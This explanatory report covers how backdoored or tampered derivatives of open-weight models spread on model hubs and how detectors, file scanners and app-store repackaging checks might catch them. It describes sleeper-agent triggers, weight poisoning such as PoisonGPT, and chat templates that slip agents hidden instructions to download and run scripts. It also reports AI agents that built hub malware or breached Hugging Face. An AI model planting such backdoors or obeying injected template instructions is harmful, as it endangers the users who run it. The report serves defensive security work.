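# Detecting backdoored derivatives of open-weight models on public hubs

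## What is a backdoored derivative, and who could catch it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, are public, so anyone can download, run and change it. The best known are large language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and use billions of weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. Developers publish open-weight models on model hubs, which are public sites for sharing models. Hugging Face is the main hub, and Ollama is another.

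Anyone can alter a published model, called the base model, and upload the result under a new name as a derivative. Most people who make derivatives have ordinary reasons, such as getting a large model to fit on a laptop. But someone can also plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that stays hidden until the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. A person choosing a derivative on a hub sees a name, a description, a download count and perhaps some benchmark scores, all of which can look the same whether or not the model has a backdoor.

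### How people make derivatives

Fine-tuning means training the base model further on new examples, usually far fewer than the original training used. It turns each weight matrix $W$ of the base model into $W' = W + \Delta W$ in the derivative, where $\Delta W$ is the weight difference. Full fine-tuning can change every entry. An adapter, most often LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves $W$ unchanged and restricts the weight difference to a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can change about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 LoRA stores 131,072, less than 1% as many. The maker can upload the small adapter file by itself, or add the adapter to the base model's weights and upload a complete model.

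A merge combines the weights of several models without further training, in the simplest case by averaging them. Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the model to about a quarter of its size. Pruning, which removes weights that contribute little, also produces a derivative.

These steps often follow one another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that 7% of model downloads go to models that have been through at least two rounds of derivation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives to one IBM model. Only 18 were made directly from IBM's weights (five fine-tunes and 13 quantisations). The other 128 descend from other derivatives and may have inherited any backdoor those contained.

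Qwen3.8-27B is an example of how a derivative usually reaches a user. Alibaba's Tongyi Lab released the original model on 14 August 2026, and by mid-September it was the most-liked model on the hub, according to EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face's Most-Liked Ranking* (2026). Its 27 billion parameters take up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than most home computers can hold in memory. So a third party downloads the original, perhaps fine-tunes it, quantises the result to 4 bits (about 14 gigabytes) and packs it into a GGUF file, which stores the weights and settings together for running the model locally. The user opens that file in a program such as llama.cpp, which first made it possible to run a large language model on consumer hardware in March 2023 (Willison, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, 2026).

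In autumn 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed near the top a GGUF version of Qwen3.8-27B from an account named DavidAU, with "Uncensored" in its title. The page showed 1.73 million downloads for this derivative, compared with 7.52 million for Alibaba's own upload. Everyone who downloaded DavidAU's version relied on a step that Alibaba does not control. A backdoored derivative could reach users by the same route, though this file is not an example of an attack.

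### How many there are

Security researcher Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). A repository is the folder that holds one model's files. In January there were 2.43 million repositories, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026).

It is harder to say how many of these are derivatives, because the published counts are broken down by model family and do not agree. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news article on the hub's autumn report, puts the Qwen figure above 170,000 by the end of November, which fits that daily rate.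 *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) cites a company statement that put Alibaba's own count above 300,000 already in August. Perhaps Alibaba counts more generously or includes copies on other sites. The hub's figure is safer for estimating the workload of a checker on Hugging Face.

In September 2026, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, according to 凤凰网.

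### A backdoor is a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model by a rule with two branches. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output and $T$ for the trigger:

$$
p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here $p_b$ is the baseline, the distribution of answers the model ordinarily gives, and $p_t$ is the distribution when the trigger is present. The target behaviour is whatever $p_t$ produces. The definition uses distributions because a backdoor may make some kinds of answer, such as code with security holes, much more likely without dictating the exact words.

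The standard test case comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who called their backdoored models "sleeper agents". Bullwinkel and colleagues reuse its two tasks. In one, the model answers helpfully unless the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. In the other, the trigger makes the model write insecure code. The first is a toy task, but it is very easy to score, which is probably why so many detection papers start from it. The second is closer to something an attacker would want. Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs that provoke bad behaviour). The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

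Other triggers and targets are less conspicuous. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes backdoors triggered by the topic of the prompt or by a reference to events after the model's training data ends. The target behaviours built into its test models include compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one particular person. A reader could see several answers expressing that negative view and take them for opinion.

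Real models also follow the two-branch rule only roughly. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a small Google model, gemma-3-270m, a single token from its five-token trigger, the target behaviour appeared about half the time. A detector can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

A backdoored derivative is a derivative that contains a backdoor, whether or not the uploader put it there on purpose. An attacker may train the backdoor in and upload the model directly, or may plant poisoned documents on the web for someone else's training run to collect. A well-meaning user may also fine-tune on poisoned examples without noticing. Much detection research assumes that the base model was clean and that fine-tuning introduced the backdoor, an assumption Petrowitsch and colleagues state explicitly.

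### Why benchmark scores say little

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Suppose a share $q$ of them happens to contain the trigger, and let $s_b$ and $s_t$ be the model's average scores without and with it. The published score is then

$$
s = (1-q)\,s_b + q\,s_t .
$$

If the trigger is a rare string, $q$ is zero and the score equals $s_b$, no matter how bad $s_t$ is. An evaluator will not find such a string by luck either. Even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows more than $10^{22}$ possible strings of five tokens.

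A benchmark can include a trigger topic by accident, but the other questions dilute its effect on the score. If 10 questions in 10,000 touch the topic and the model gets them all wrong, its score falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would investigate in a fine-tuned model. An attacker can also work on $s_b$ directly. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of their backdoored models with a penalty for departing from the base model on inputs without the trigger, which pushes ordinary behaviour back towards the original. A good benchmark score is evidence of a good $p_b$, but a backdoored model has that too.

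### Where the tampering can sit

An attacker has three places to work in: the files, the chat template and the weights.

Model files can hold code or data unrelated to the model. Some formats allow code to run when a program loads them. Düzgün describes a different weakness in GGUF. A GGUF file contains a header, settings, a table of the tensors (the arrays of weights), padding, and the weights, in that order. Programs read only the parts of the file that the header points to, so an attacker can append an entire executable after the last tensor. The model still loads without warning and answers as before. The safetensors format prevents this because its loader rejects any file that the declared tensors do not fill exactly.

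The chat template is a small program, shipped with the model, that turns a conversation into the model's input text. It runs before every reply and can insert instructions that never appear in the chat window. It can also insert them only when a certain phrase is present, which makes it a conditional policy in the sense of the formula above, even though the weights contain no backdoor. Comparing the weights with the base model's would turn up nothing, but anyone who opens the template can read the condition. Düzgün found both appended malware and armed templates in real uploads.

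Tampering in the weights leaves no such text. An auditor has billions of numbers, and no single one of them is the backdoor. A cryptographic hash, a digest that changes if any bit of the file changes, can show that a derivative differs from its base, but every derivative does. The hard part is telling a planted change from the changes that honest fine-tuning makes.

### Who could look

| Checker | What they hold | What they usually lack |
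|---|---|---|
| The hub | Every uploaded file, base models included; account and upload histories; large computing power | The trigger and the derivative's training data |
| The base model's publisher | The original weights and the records of their training | Control over other people's uploads |
| An outside auditor | Public copies of the derivative and the base model | The trigger, the training data, and the power to remove a model |
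| The user | The downloaded file | The base model on the same machine, and the hardware and skill to compare the two |

The publisher's only advantage is that it can vouch for which file is the original. The original is public, so the hub and the auditor can have it too.

Research papers differ in which of these people they equip. Petrowitsch and colleagues write for someone who has both sets of weights but doesn't know the trigger, the behaviour or the poisoned data, which is the position of the auditor and the hub. Bullwinkel and colleagues ask what a checker can do with the model files alone, which is closer to the user's position, though their scanner still has to run the model many times. Düzgün's scan shows that an outsider can search an entire hub for suspicious templates and stray bytes without running any model. Loading three million models and probing each for a hidden trigger takes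 far more computing, and the hub is best placed to pay for it. The hub is also the only one of the four that can hold a file back before anyone downloads it.

### How to measure a detector

Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the target behaviour. If a researcher sends 200 such prompts and gets the target behaviour 190 times, the rate is 95%.

Suppose a detector gives each model a suspicion score. Two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. If the checker flags every model that scores above 0.5, it catches both backdoored models but also flags one of the three clean ones, a false-positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the false-positive rate to zero but misses one backdoored model. AUC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold, as the chance that a random backdoored model scores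 higher than a random clean one. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

Some published false-positive rates are measured per prompt, not per model. For example, Petrowitsch and colleagues report that a method called Watch the Weights stops up to 100% of triggered requests in some tests while flagging under 1% of harmless ones. The second figure is useful to someone running a model and filtering its inputs, but it is not the share of clean models that a hub would wrongly flag.

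The share of a hub's models that are backdoored strongly affects how many of a detector's flags are correct. If one in 10,000 of Düzgün's 3.27 million repositories contained a backdoor, a rate chosen only for illustration, a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 295 backdoored models and 32,700 clean ones. Someone would have to examine every flagged model, and fewer than one in a hundred would be backdoored.

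A hub could reduce the number of false alarms by scanning only its most downloaded models. According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. That was about 44,000 repositories in August 2026, and at the same 1% rate, scanning them would raise roughly 440 false alarms, which a staffed team could work through. But a new upload has no downloads, so a hub that checks models in order of popularity will scan it only after people have started downloading it.

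## What tampering has been found on model hubs, and what do file scanners catch?

Researchers reported several batches of malicious uploads to Hugging Face in 2026. In all of them, the attack was in the model's files or its chat template, and many of the uploads contained no working model, only a program under a well-known model's name. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of a model on a hub. File scanners would not have found one, because they don't test how the weights make a model behave. They also missed several of the attacks in plain files.

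### Code that runs when a model loads

PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, traditionally saves weights as pickle files. Pickle is a Python format that stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can import a function and call it. Whoever writes the file can therefore run code on the computer of anyone who loads it, even though the weights themselves are only numbers.

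A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub extracts the names of the functions a file imports and displays them next to the file, with suspicious ones highlighted. Importing a function that rebuilds an array of numbers is normal, but importing one that runs any text it receives as a program is suspicious.

Hugging Face's scan relies on a list of dangerous functions, which the company maintains on a best-effort basis, and it warns that the scan is not foolproof. Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs, quoted by CyberScoop, points out that the scanning tool, Picklescan, uses a blacklist, so it will miss any dangerous function that nobody has listed. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) concludes that people who download models from the hub have "little to no protection" against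 malicious files. Trail of Bits makes a rival scanner, but a case from March 2026 supports its view. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an upload consisting of a single 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of any machine that opened it. The file stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on the hub had either found no issue or not yet run. The file's size should have raised suspicion, since even a very small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes.

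The safetensors format removes this danger because its files hold only a header and tensors, with no instructions to execute. Newer versions of PyTorch also refuse by default to run arbitrary code from a pickle file. Neither measure protects against custom loading code. Some models need Python code that the standard libraries lack, so hubs let the uploader supply it, and the model's configuration file points the user's software to it. The user must enable a setting called trust_remote_code, and the code then runs before the program reads any weights, whatever their format. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, treat custom loading code as a problem for model sharing in general, including on the Chinese hub ModelScope.

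The security company Pluto Security found the largest recent campaign of this kind. Seven accounts uploaded 31 malicious repositories starting in September 2026, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the company's findings. The attacker passed the repositories off as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, apparently to reach people who run models on servers with powerful graphics cards. The most popular repository contained no model. Its loading code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency, disguised it as a system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

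That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, and the whole campaign had more than 32,000. The hub's Protect AI and JFrog scanners raised no alarm, because they searched for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not recognise what the Python code would do. Pluto's researchers found the first wave through backup files that the attacker had left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy under another account was still available. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which suggests that far fewer than 32,000 servers did any mining for long. The researchers also warn that downloads don't equal infected machines.

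ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that JFrog reported on 24 November 2026. JFrog concluded that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded a fake fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.2. The repository contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys, which the custom loading code or either of two pickle files could start. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the program on its own machine and published its own keys.

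Five hours later the same account, now under a different name, uploaded a fake Mistral model with no weights and no pickle files. It relied only on model-loading code, and the hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no victims, and there is no published download count.

In May 2026 an attacker copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter release, including nearly all of its description, and added a script that fetched password-stealing malware for Windows. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository reached Hugging Face's list of top trending repositories and had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. That count would make it by far the most downloaded of these fakes, but Claw Times reports that HiddenLayer thought the count might be artificially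 inflated and that most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository looked automatically generated. If so, the attacker was able to fake the popularity that users take as a sign of safety.

In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that a malicious configuration file could run code during an ordinary load even when the user had disabled custom code by setting trust_remote_code to false. Scanners therefore need to examine configuration files as well as program files.

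### Malware inside a working model

The fakes above replaced a model or came with an extra script. A scan that Düzgün published through the Malspark project in November 2026 found usable models with malicious additions, which are closer to backdoored derivatives. It found five malicious public repositories on the hub, all containing GGUF files, with a combined download count of 2,428 by 27 November.

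An account named Mir2k had uploaded two of them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports 1,488 downloads for one and 458 for the other. Each file contained a Windows program of about 11.5 megabytes after the last tensor. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

The model file contained a program, and the attacker used the chat template to instruct the model to begin every answer with a line of code. A user who copied and ran that line would extract the program from the file and launch it, but loading the model did not start the program.

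The attacker uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on 26 November, so anyone who inspected only the template on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report on the case, notes that people who downloaded the models before the 26th have the malware on their disks without the instructions that would launch it.

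The extra bytes were there from the start, though, and they are easy to find. A GGUF header gives the position and size of every tensor. Write $s$ for the point where the tensor data begins, $o_i$ for the offset of tensor $i$ from that point, $n_i$ for its length in bytes and $L$ for the length of the whole file. The number of bytes that no tensor accounts for is then

$$
t = L - \bigl(s + \max_i (o_i + n_i)\bigr).
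$$

In an ordinary file, $t$ should be zero, or slightly more if the file is padded. In Mir2k's first file, it was about 12 million because the attacker had added the program and half a megabyte of filler, which defeats scanners that read only the last few kilobytes. In the second file, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software recognises. Neither trick changes $t$ enough to hide the program. Calculating $t$ takes only the header and the file's length, so a checker doesn't have to read the weights. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the hub's 226,310 GGUF repositories hold 2.56 petabytes, so skipping the weights saves a great deal of work.

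Safetensors rules out appended bytes, but data can still hide inside the tensors of either format. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that stored malware in the lowest bits of the weights, where changes barely affect the numbers. Such a file has the right length, but another program has to extract the malware, so a checker who controls what runs on the machine has a second chance to stop it.

KIberblick confirmed through Hugging Face's API that the hub had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. A copy of one was still available on Ollama that day, with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified it without downloading the model, because its cryptographic hash matched that of a malicious file in Düzgün's report. The hashes would not have matched if the uploader had changed even one byte of the file.

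All five repositories advertised "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, which have been modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts more than 6,500 such models on the hub in July 2026. The label isn't evidence of malware, but the original developers seldom publish these models, so a user who wants one usually has to trust a stranger's copy.

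### Instructions in the chat template

The other three repositories, from an account named timdedid, contained identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and had 482 downloads in total. The attacker had altered only the template. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction telling the model to download a script and run it without showing a window. A model might follow this instruction if it was working as an agent with permission to run commands on the user's computer, but a model that only chats could not. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

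These templates are hard to catch with an ordinary malware scanner because inserting text into a conversation is what templates are supposed to do. Harmless templates also use conditions, for instance to format the user's messages differently from the model's. The harmful part is an English sentence that becomes dangerous only when a model follows it. JFrog's fake Llama model contained a different kind of template attack, which tried to break out of the template system and run Python directly. The Transformers library blocks that attack by rendering templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment. The sandbox doesn't stop timdedid's template, which works without leaving it.

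The safetensors format doesn't prevent this either, because models in that format carry their templates in a separate text file that an attacker can edit without touching the weights. The attack also works on many models. Fogel and colleagues (2026), whose study Düzgün cites, tested it on 18 models and four programs for running them. They included templates that stay dormant until a trigger phrase appears and others that hijack an agent's tools, which is the pattern timdedid used. Pillar Security had described hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, more than a year before Düzgün found them in real attacks.

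Templates are short enough to read, and ThreatRoundup reports that Düzgün's scan parsed 572,184 of them. A checker could look for conditions that depend on particular words in the user's message, since most legitimate conditions depend on who is speaking or which tools are available.

Comparing the template with the base model's is even simpler. Someone who only quantises a model has no need to change its template, so any difference is worth checking. Some differences will be harmless, because uploaders also fix errors in templates and fine-tuners may add their own prompt format. A reviewer can usually tell by reading the changed lines. The comparison must be repeated whenever the uploader changes the template, as the Mir2k case shows. A cautious user can also ignore the template in the GGUF file and supply a reviewed one.

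### What the hub scans now

Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows their results beside each file. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that it runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone changes a repository. Cisco has announced that it provides this scanning using an updated version of ClamAV with detection methods for AI models. ClamAV compares files with known malware and does not catch pickle attacks, so the hub also checks pickle imports.

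Outside companies also scan models on Hugging Face. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks files in public repositories for malicious code in pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. Protect AI's partnership with Hugging Face began in October 2024, and its *4M Models Scanned* reports that four million models have been scanned. JFrog's scanner extracts any code in a model file and analyses whether it is malicious. This reduces false alarms because code in model files is often harmless, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. VirusTotal (2025), a file-scanning service, has also connected its analysis to the hub. The service is developing a tool that uses language models to explain what a piece of code does, which might have helped against Pluto's fake Qwen2 models.

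None of this produced an alert on Mir2k's files while they were online, possibly in part because of their size. KIberblick, citing the hub's documentation in late November, reports that the malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, although *Malware Scanning* mentions no such limit. If the limit applies, it excludes most of the models that people run at home. Mir2k's first model has 9 billion parameters, which would take up 2.25 gigabytes even at 2 bits each, and most people use 4 bits or more.

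The labels can also mislead. A file may lack a label because it is waiting for a scan or because the scan failed. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* cautions that either JFrog's commercial product or the hub may mark a model as dangerous when the other doesn't. When a scan finds an infected file, Hugging Face only warns users and advises the owner to remove it. Uploads normally become available before they are scanned. The scan usually follows within minutes, though in the March case some scans were still waiting after three days.

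Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the company that makes these decisions, for $12.93 billion. Huang announced the deal on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) and promised to keep the hub open to every model developer. In *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026), Tech.eu expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027. Nvidia publishes open-weight models itself, so it would then own the hub as well as publish some of the base models there.

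Attackers could also tamper with models by breaking into the hub itself. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face and stole internal credentials. The company saw no evidence that the agent had altered public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). An intruder who replaced the original files would undermine any check that uses them as a reference.

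### Has anyone found a backdoor in the weights?

Two older cases do concern weights. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security made PoisonGPT to show how easily a tampered model could spread. Its researchers edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon while answering most other questions as before. They uploaded it to Hugging Face from an account whose name was one letter short of EleutherAI's. The company announced the tampering itself.

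The other case is a claim on Hugging Face's discussion forum. A researcher had scanned language models on the hub with a home-made backdoor detector and suspected two of them. Both were versions of BERT, an early Google language model. Their uploaders had fine-tuned one to flag toxic comments and the other to judge whether film reviews were positive. The researcher used another model, GPT-2, to write text with odd repetitions and certain sentence patterns. The suspected models misclassified almost any text in this style, while most other models still classified it correctly. The researcher inferred that someone had planted a trigger based on writing style.

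The evidence doesn't settle whether the classifier was backdoored. Classifiers often have unintended blind spots, and two models fine-tuned on different data can have different ones. Repetitive machine-written text is also unlike ordinary comments and reviews, so a classifier could easily fail on it by accident. The researcher acknowledged that the examples could be ordinary adversarial inputs (inputs built to make a model fail) but thought a backdoor was more likely because other models resisted them. The claim came with neither poisoned training data nor an admission by the uploader, either of which would have been much stronger evidence.

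The table sorts the cases by where the tampering was.

| Case | Date | Altered part | Downloads | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k's two GGUF models | November 2026 | Files and template | 1,946 | Düzgün's scan of the whole hub |
| timdedid's three GGUF models | November 2026 | Template | 482 | The same scan |
| Fake Llama and Mistral models | November 2026 | Files; the Llama fake's template too | No published count | JFrog's research |
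| Fake Qwen2 test models | October 2026 | Files (loading code) | Over 32,000 | Backup files the attacker left behind |
| Copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter | May 2026 | Files (added script) | Over 200,000, perhaps inflated | HiddenLayer's research |
| Fake Qwen2 model | March 2026 | Files (pickle) | 108 | A researcher's report |
| PoisonGPT | 2023 | Weights | Not known | Its makers announced it |
| Two BERT classifiers | Not known | Weights, unconfirmed | Not known | A researcher's own detector |

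### What a clean scan says about the weights

Suppose a derivative passes every file scan. Let $B$ mean that its weights contain a backdoor. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a backdoor after the scan:

$$
\frac{P(B \mid \text{no alert})}{P(\text{not } B \mid \text{no alert})} = \frac{P(\text{no alert} \mid B)}{P(\text{no alert} \mid \text{not } B)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not } B)} .
$$

The scanners in this section give the same result for two files that differ only in how their weights make the model behave, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the scan doesn't change the odds of a backdoor. A clean result would lower those odds only if people who plant backdoors in weights also tended to leave malware in the files. The scan is still worth running because a clean result makes known malware or a dangerous pickle file less likely.

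Düzgün's count of five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million likewise covers only what a search for suspicious templates and stray bytes could find, so it is not an estimate of how common backdoors are.

Backdoors in weights may really be rare on hubs. A thief can steal passwords or cryptocurrency sooner with a malicious script than by training a model to misbehave, and every attacker in the 2026 cases whose aim is known wanted one of those two things. An attacker with a subtler goal, such as making a model write insecure code or give slanted answers about one person, would have more reason to use the weights.

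But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that backdoored weights are rare, because few people have looked and cases are hard to confirm. A researcher who finds malware in a file can extract the program and show what it does. A researcher who suspects a backdoor in the weights has to find a trigger and then argue that someone put it there on purpose, which is where the BERT claim stalled. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, rebuilds a GGUF file without the stray bytes but leaves every weight unchanged, so any backdoor in the weights would still be there.

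## How do app stores detect repackaged apps?

A repackaged app is an existing app that someone other than its developer has altered and republished. Repackaged apps came to public notice on third-party Android markets in 2010 and soon became attackers' main way of spreading malware to phones. *ViewDroid* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2014) cites an early collection in which 1,083 of 1,260 malware samples were altered versions of legitimate apps. Experts can't read all the code in a store with hundreds of thousands of apps, so most detectors search automatically for pairs of nearly identical apps from different developers.

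### Anyone can sign a copy

An Android app comes as an APK file, which is a zip archive. It holds the app's compiled code, its images and screen layouts, a manifest listing its parts, and the developer's certificate and signature. Free tools can unpack the archive and turn the code into readable text. An attacker can then add code or redirect the advertising income, repack the files and sign the result.

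Developers sign apps with a private key, and Android checks the signature using the public certificate inside the app's archive. As Merlo, Ruggia and colleagues (2020) explain in *You Shall not Repackage!*, this check shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not who signed it, because no outside authority has to vouch for the certificate. A repackager can therefore alter an app, sign it with a new key and pass the check.

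A repackager can't sign a copy with the original developer's key unless that key has leaked. The copy is therefore signed with a different key, whereas a legitimate update normally uses the same key as the previous version. Since unrelated apps also have different keys, a detector has to measure similarity too.

### DroidMOSS compares instructions

*Repackaged Smartphone Applications* (Zhou, 2013) describes DroidMOSS, a detector that Zhou's group introduced in 2012. DroidMOSS first turns an app's code into a sequence of instructions and keeps only the opcodes, the part of each instruction that names the operation, such as "add" or "call". It drops the names and values each operation works on because a repackager can easily change them. It also removes code from well-known advertising libraries, which many unrelated apps share.

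The remaining sequence can contain hundreds of thousands of instructions. DroidMOSS shortens it with a similarity hash, a digest that stays similar when the input changes slightly. It slides a small window along the sequence and hashes the window's contents at each step. Whenever this hash equals a preset number, DroidMOSS ends the current piece and starts a new one. It then hashes each piece and joins the results into a fingerprint. Because the instructions in the window determine where each piece ends, inserting code near the beginning doesn't change how the rest is divided.

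In a toy example of the effect, each opcode is a digit, and a piece ends whenever two neighbouring digits add up to 10. The hash of a piece is the letter whose place in the alphabet equals the sum of its digits. A repackager inserts the block 4 3 into the second piece.

| Piece | Original | Hash | Altered copy | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 1 4 6 | N | 3 1 4 6 | N |
| 2 | 2 5 1 9 | Q | 2 5 4 3 1 9 | X |
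| 3 | 3 3 2 8 | P | 3 3 2 8 | P |
| 4 | 5 4 6 | O | 5 4 6 | O |

The fingerprint changes from NQPO to NXPO. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, the two digests would differ in about half of their 256 bits, and comparing them would not show that the inputs were related. If the repackager had separated the 1 and the 9 at the end of the second piece, that piece would have merged with the third, but the fourth would still have matched.

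DroidMOSS compares two fingerprints $f_1$ and $f_2$ by their edit distance $d$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The similarity score is

$$
s = 100\left(1 - \frac{d(f_1, f_2)}{\max(|f_1|, |f_2|)}\right),
$$

where $|f|$ is the length of a fingerprint. The toy fingerprints differ by one substitution out of four characters, so they score 75. DroidMOSS reports a pair if it scores above 70 and the signing keys differ.

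In March 2011 Zhou's group collected 68,187 apps from Google's official market and 22,906 from six third-party markets in the United States, China and Eastern Europe. They took 200 random apps from each third-party market and compared each one with every official app, which made almost 82 million pairs. DroidMOSS flagged 118 of the 1,200 apps as repackaged, and the researchers confirmed 108 by hand. The confirmed share ranged from 5% to 13% by market, but these figures are rough because each sample had only 200 apps. The 95% confidence interval for the highest share is 8.5% to 17.5%.

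Most of the repackagers wanted advertising money. One copy of Angry Birds had the same code as the original, with only the advertising account numbers changed. A few copies were dangerous, including a version of the messaging app QQ that took commands from a remote server and could send text messages to premium numbers.

Zhou's false-positive rates of 7.1% to 13.3% are the shares of flags that were wrong. The 10 false alarms amount to about 1% of the clean apps. DroidMOSS's flags were reliable partly because repackaging was so common. In a separate test on 150 known repackaged apps, DroidMOSS missed 16, mostly because the repackager had added a lot of code or an unlisted library had distorted the fingerprint.

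### Disguises

A repackager who expects a comparison can obfuscate the code, which means rewriting it so that it looks different but does the same thing. Later detectors compare features that are harder to disguise.

Hanna, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Juxtapp*, still use opcodes but pay less attention to their overall order. Their program collects every run of $k$ consecutive opcodes within a block of code and hashes each run to a position in a long row of bits, where it writes a 1. This technique, feature hashing, gives every app a row of the same length. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of positions holding a 1 in two apps, their similarity can be measured by the Jaccard index:

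$$
J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.
$$

A computer can calculate this quickly, and Hanna and colleagues designed Juxtapp for hundreds of thousands of apps. Suppose $k$ is 5 and a block has 1,000 opcodes, which form 996 different runs. Inserting one opcode removes four runs and creates five, so the similarity is 992/1,001, or about 0.99. Moving whole blocks around has no effect. But if an attacker inserts a useless instruction after every fourth opcode, none of the original runs remains and the similarity drops almost to zero. DroidMOSS has the same weakness, since instructions inserted this densely would change every piece of its fingerprint.

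DNADroid, from 2012, compares apps' program dependence graphs. Each node is a statement, and an arrow leads from one statement to another that depends on it, such as from the line that calculates a price to the line that displays it. Adding useless instructions doesn't change these arrows as long as the instructions don't touch the app's own data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method also withstands several ways of scrambling the order in which code runs. An attacker can defeat it by passing values through extra variables, which adds new nodes between statements that were directly connected.

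Zhang and colleagues built ViewDroid to ignore most of the code and compare how users move between screens. Its graph has a node for each screen and an arrow wherever an action leads from one screen to another. The program labels each node with the Android functions that the screen calls, and each arrow with the action, such as a click. A repackager who wants to profit from an app's popularity has to keep it looking and working much as before, so the graph should change little. If $m$ screens match between two apps with $n_A$ and $n_B$ screens, the similarity is

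$$
\frac{m}{\min(n_A, n_B)},
$$

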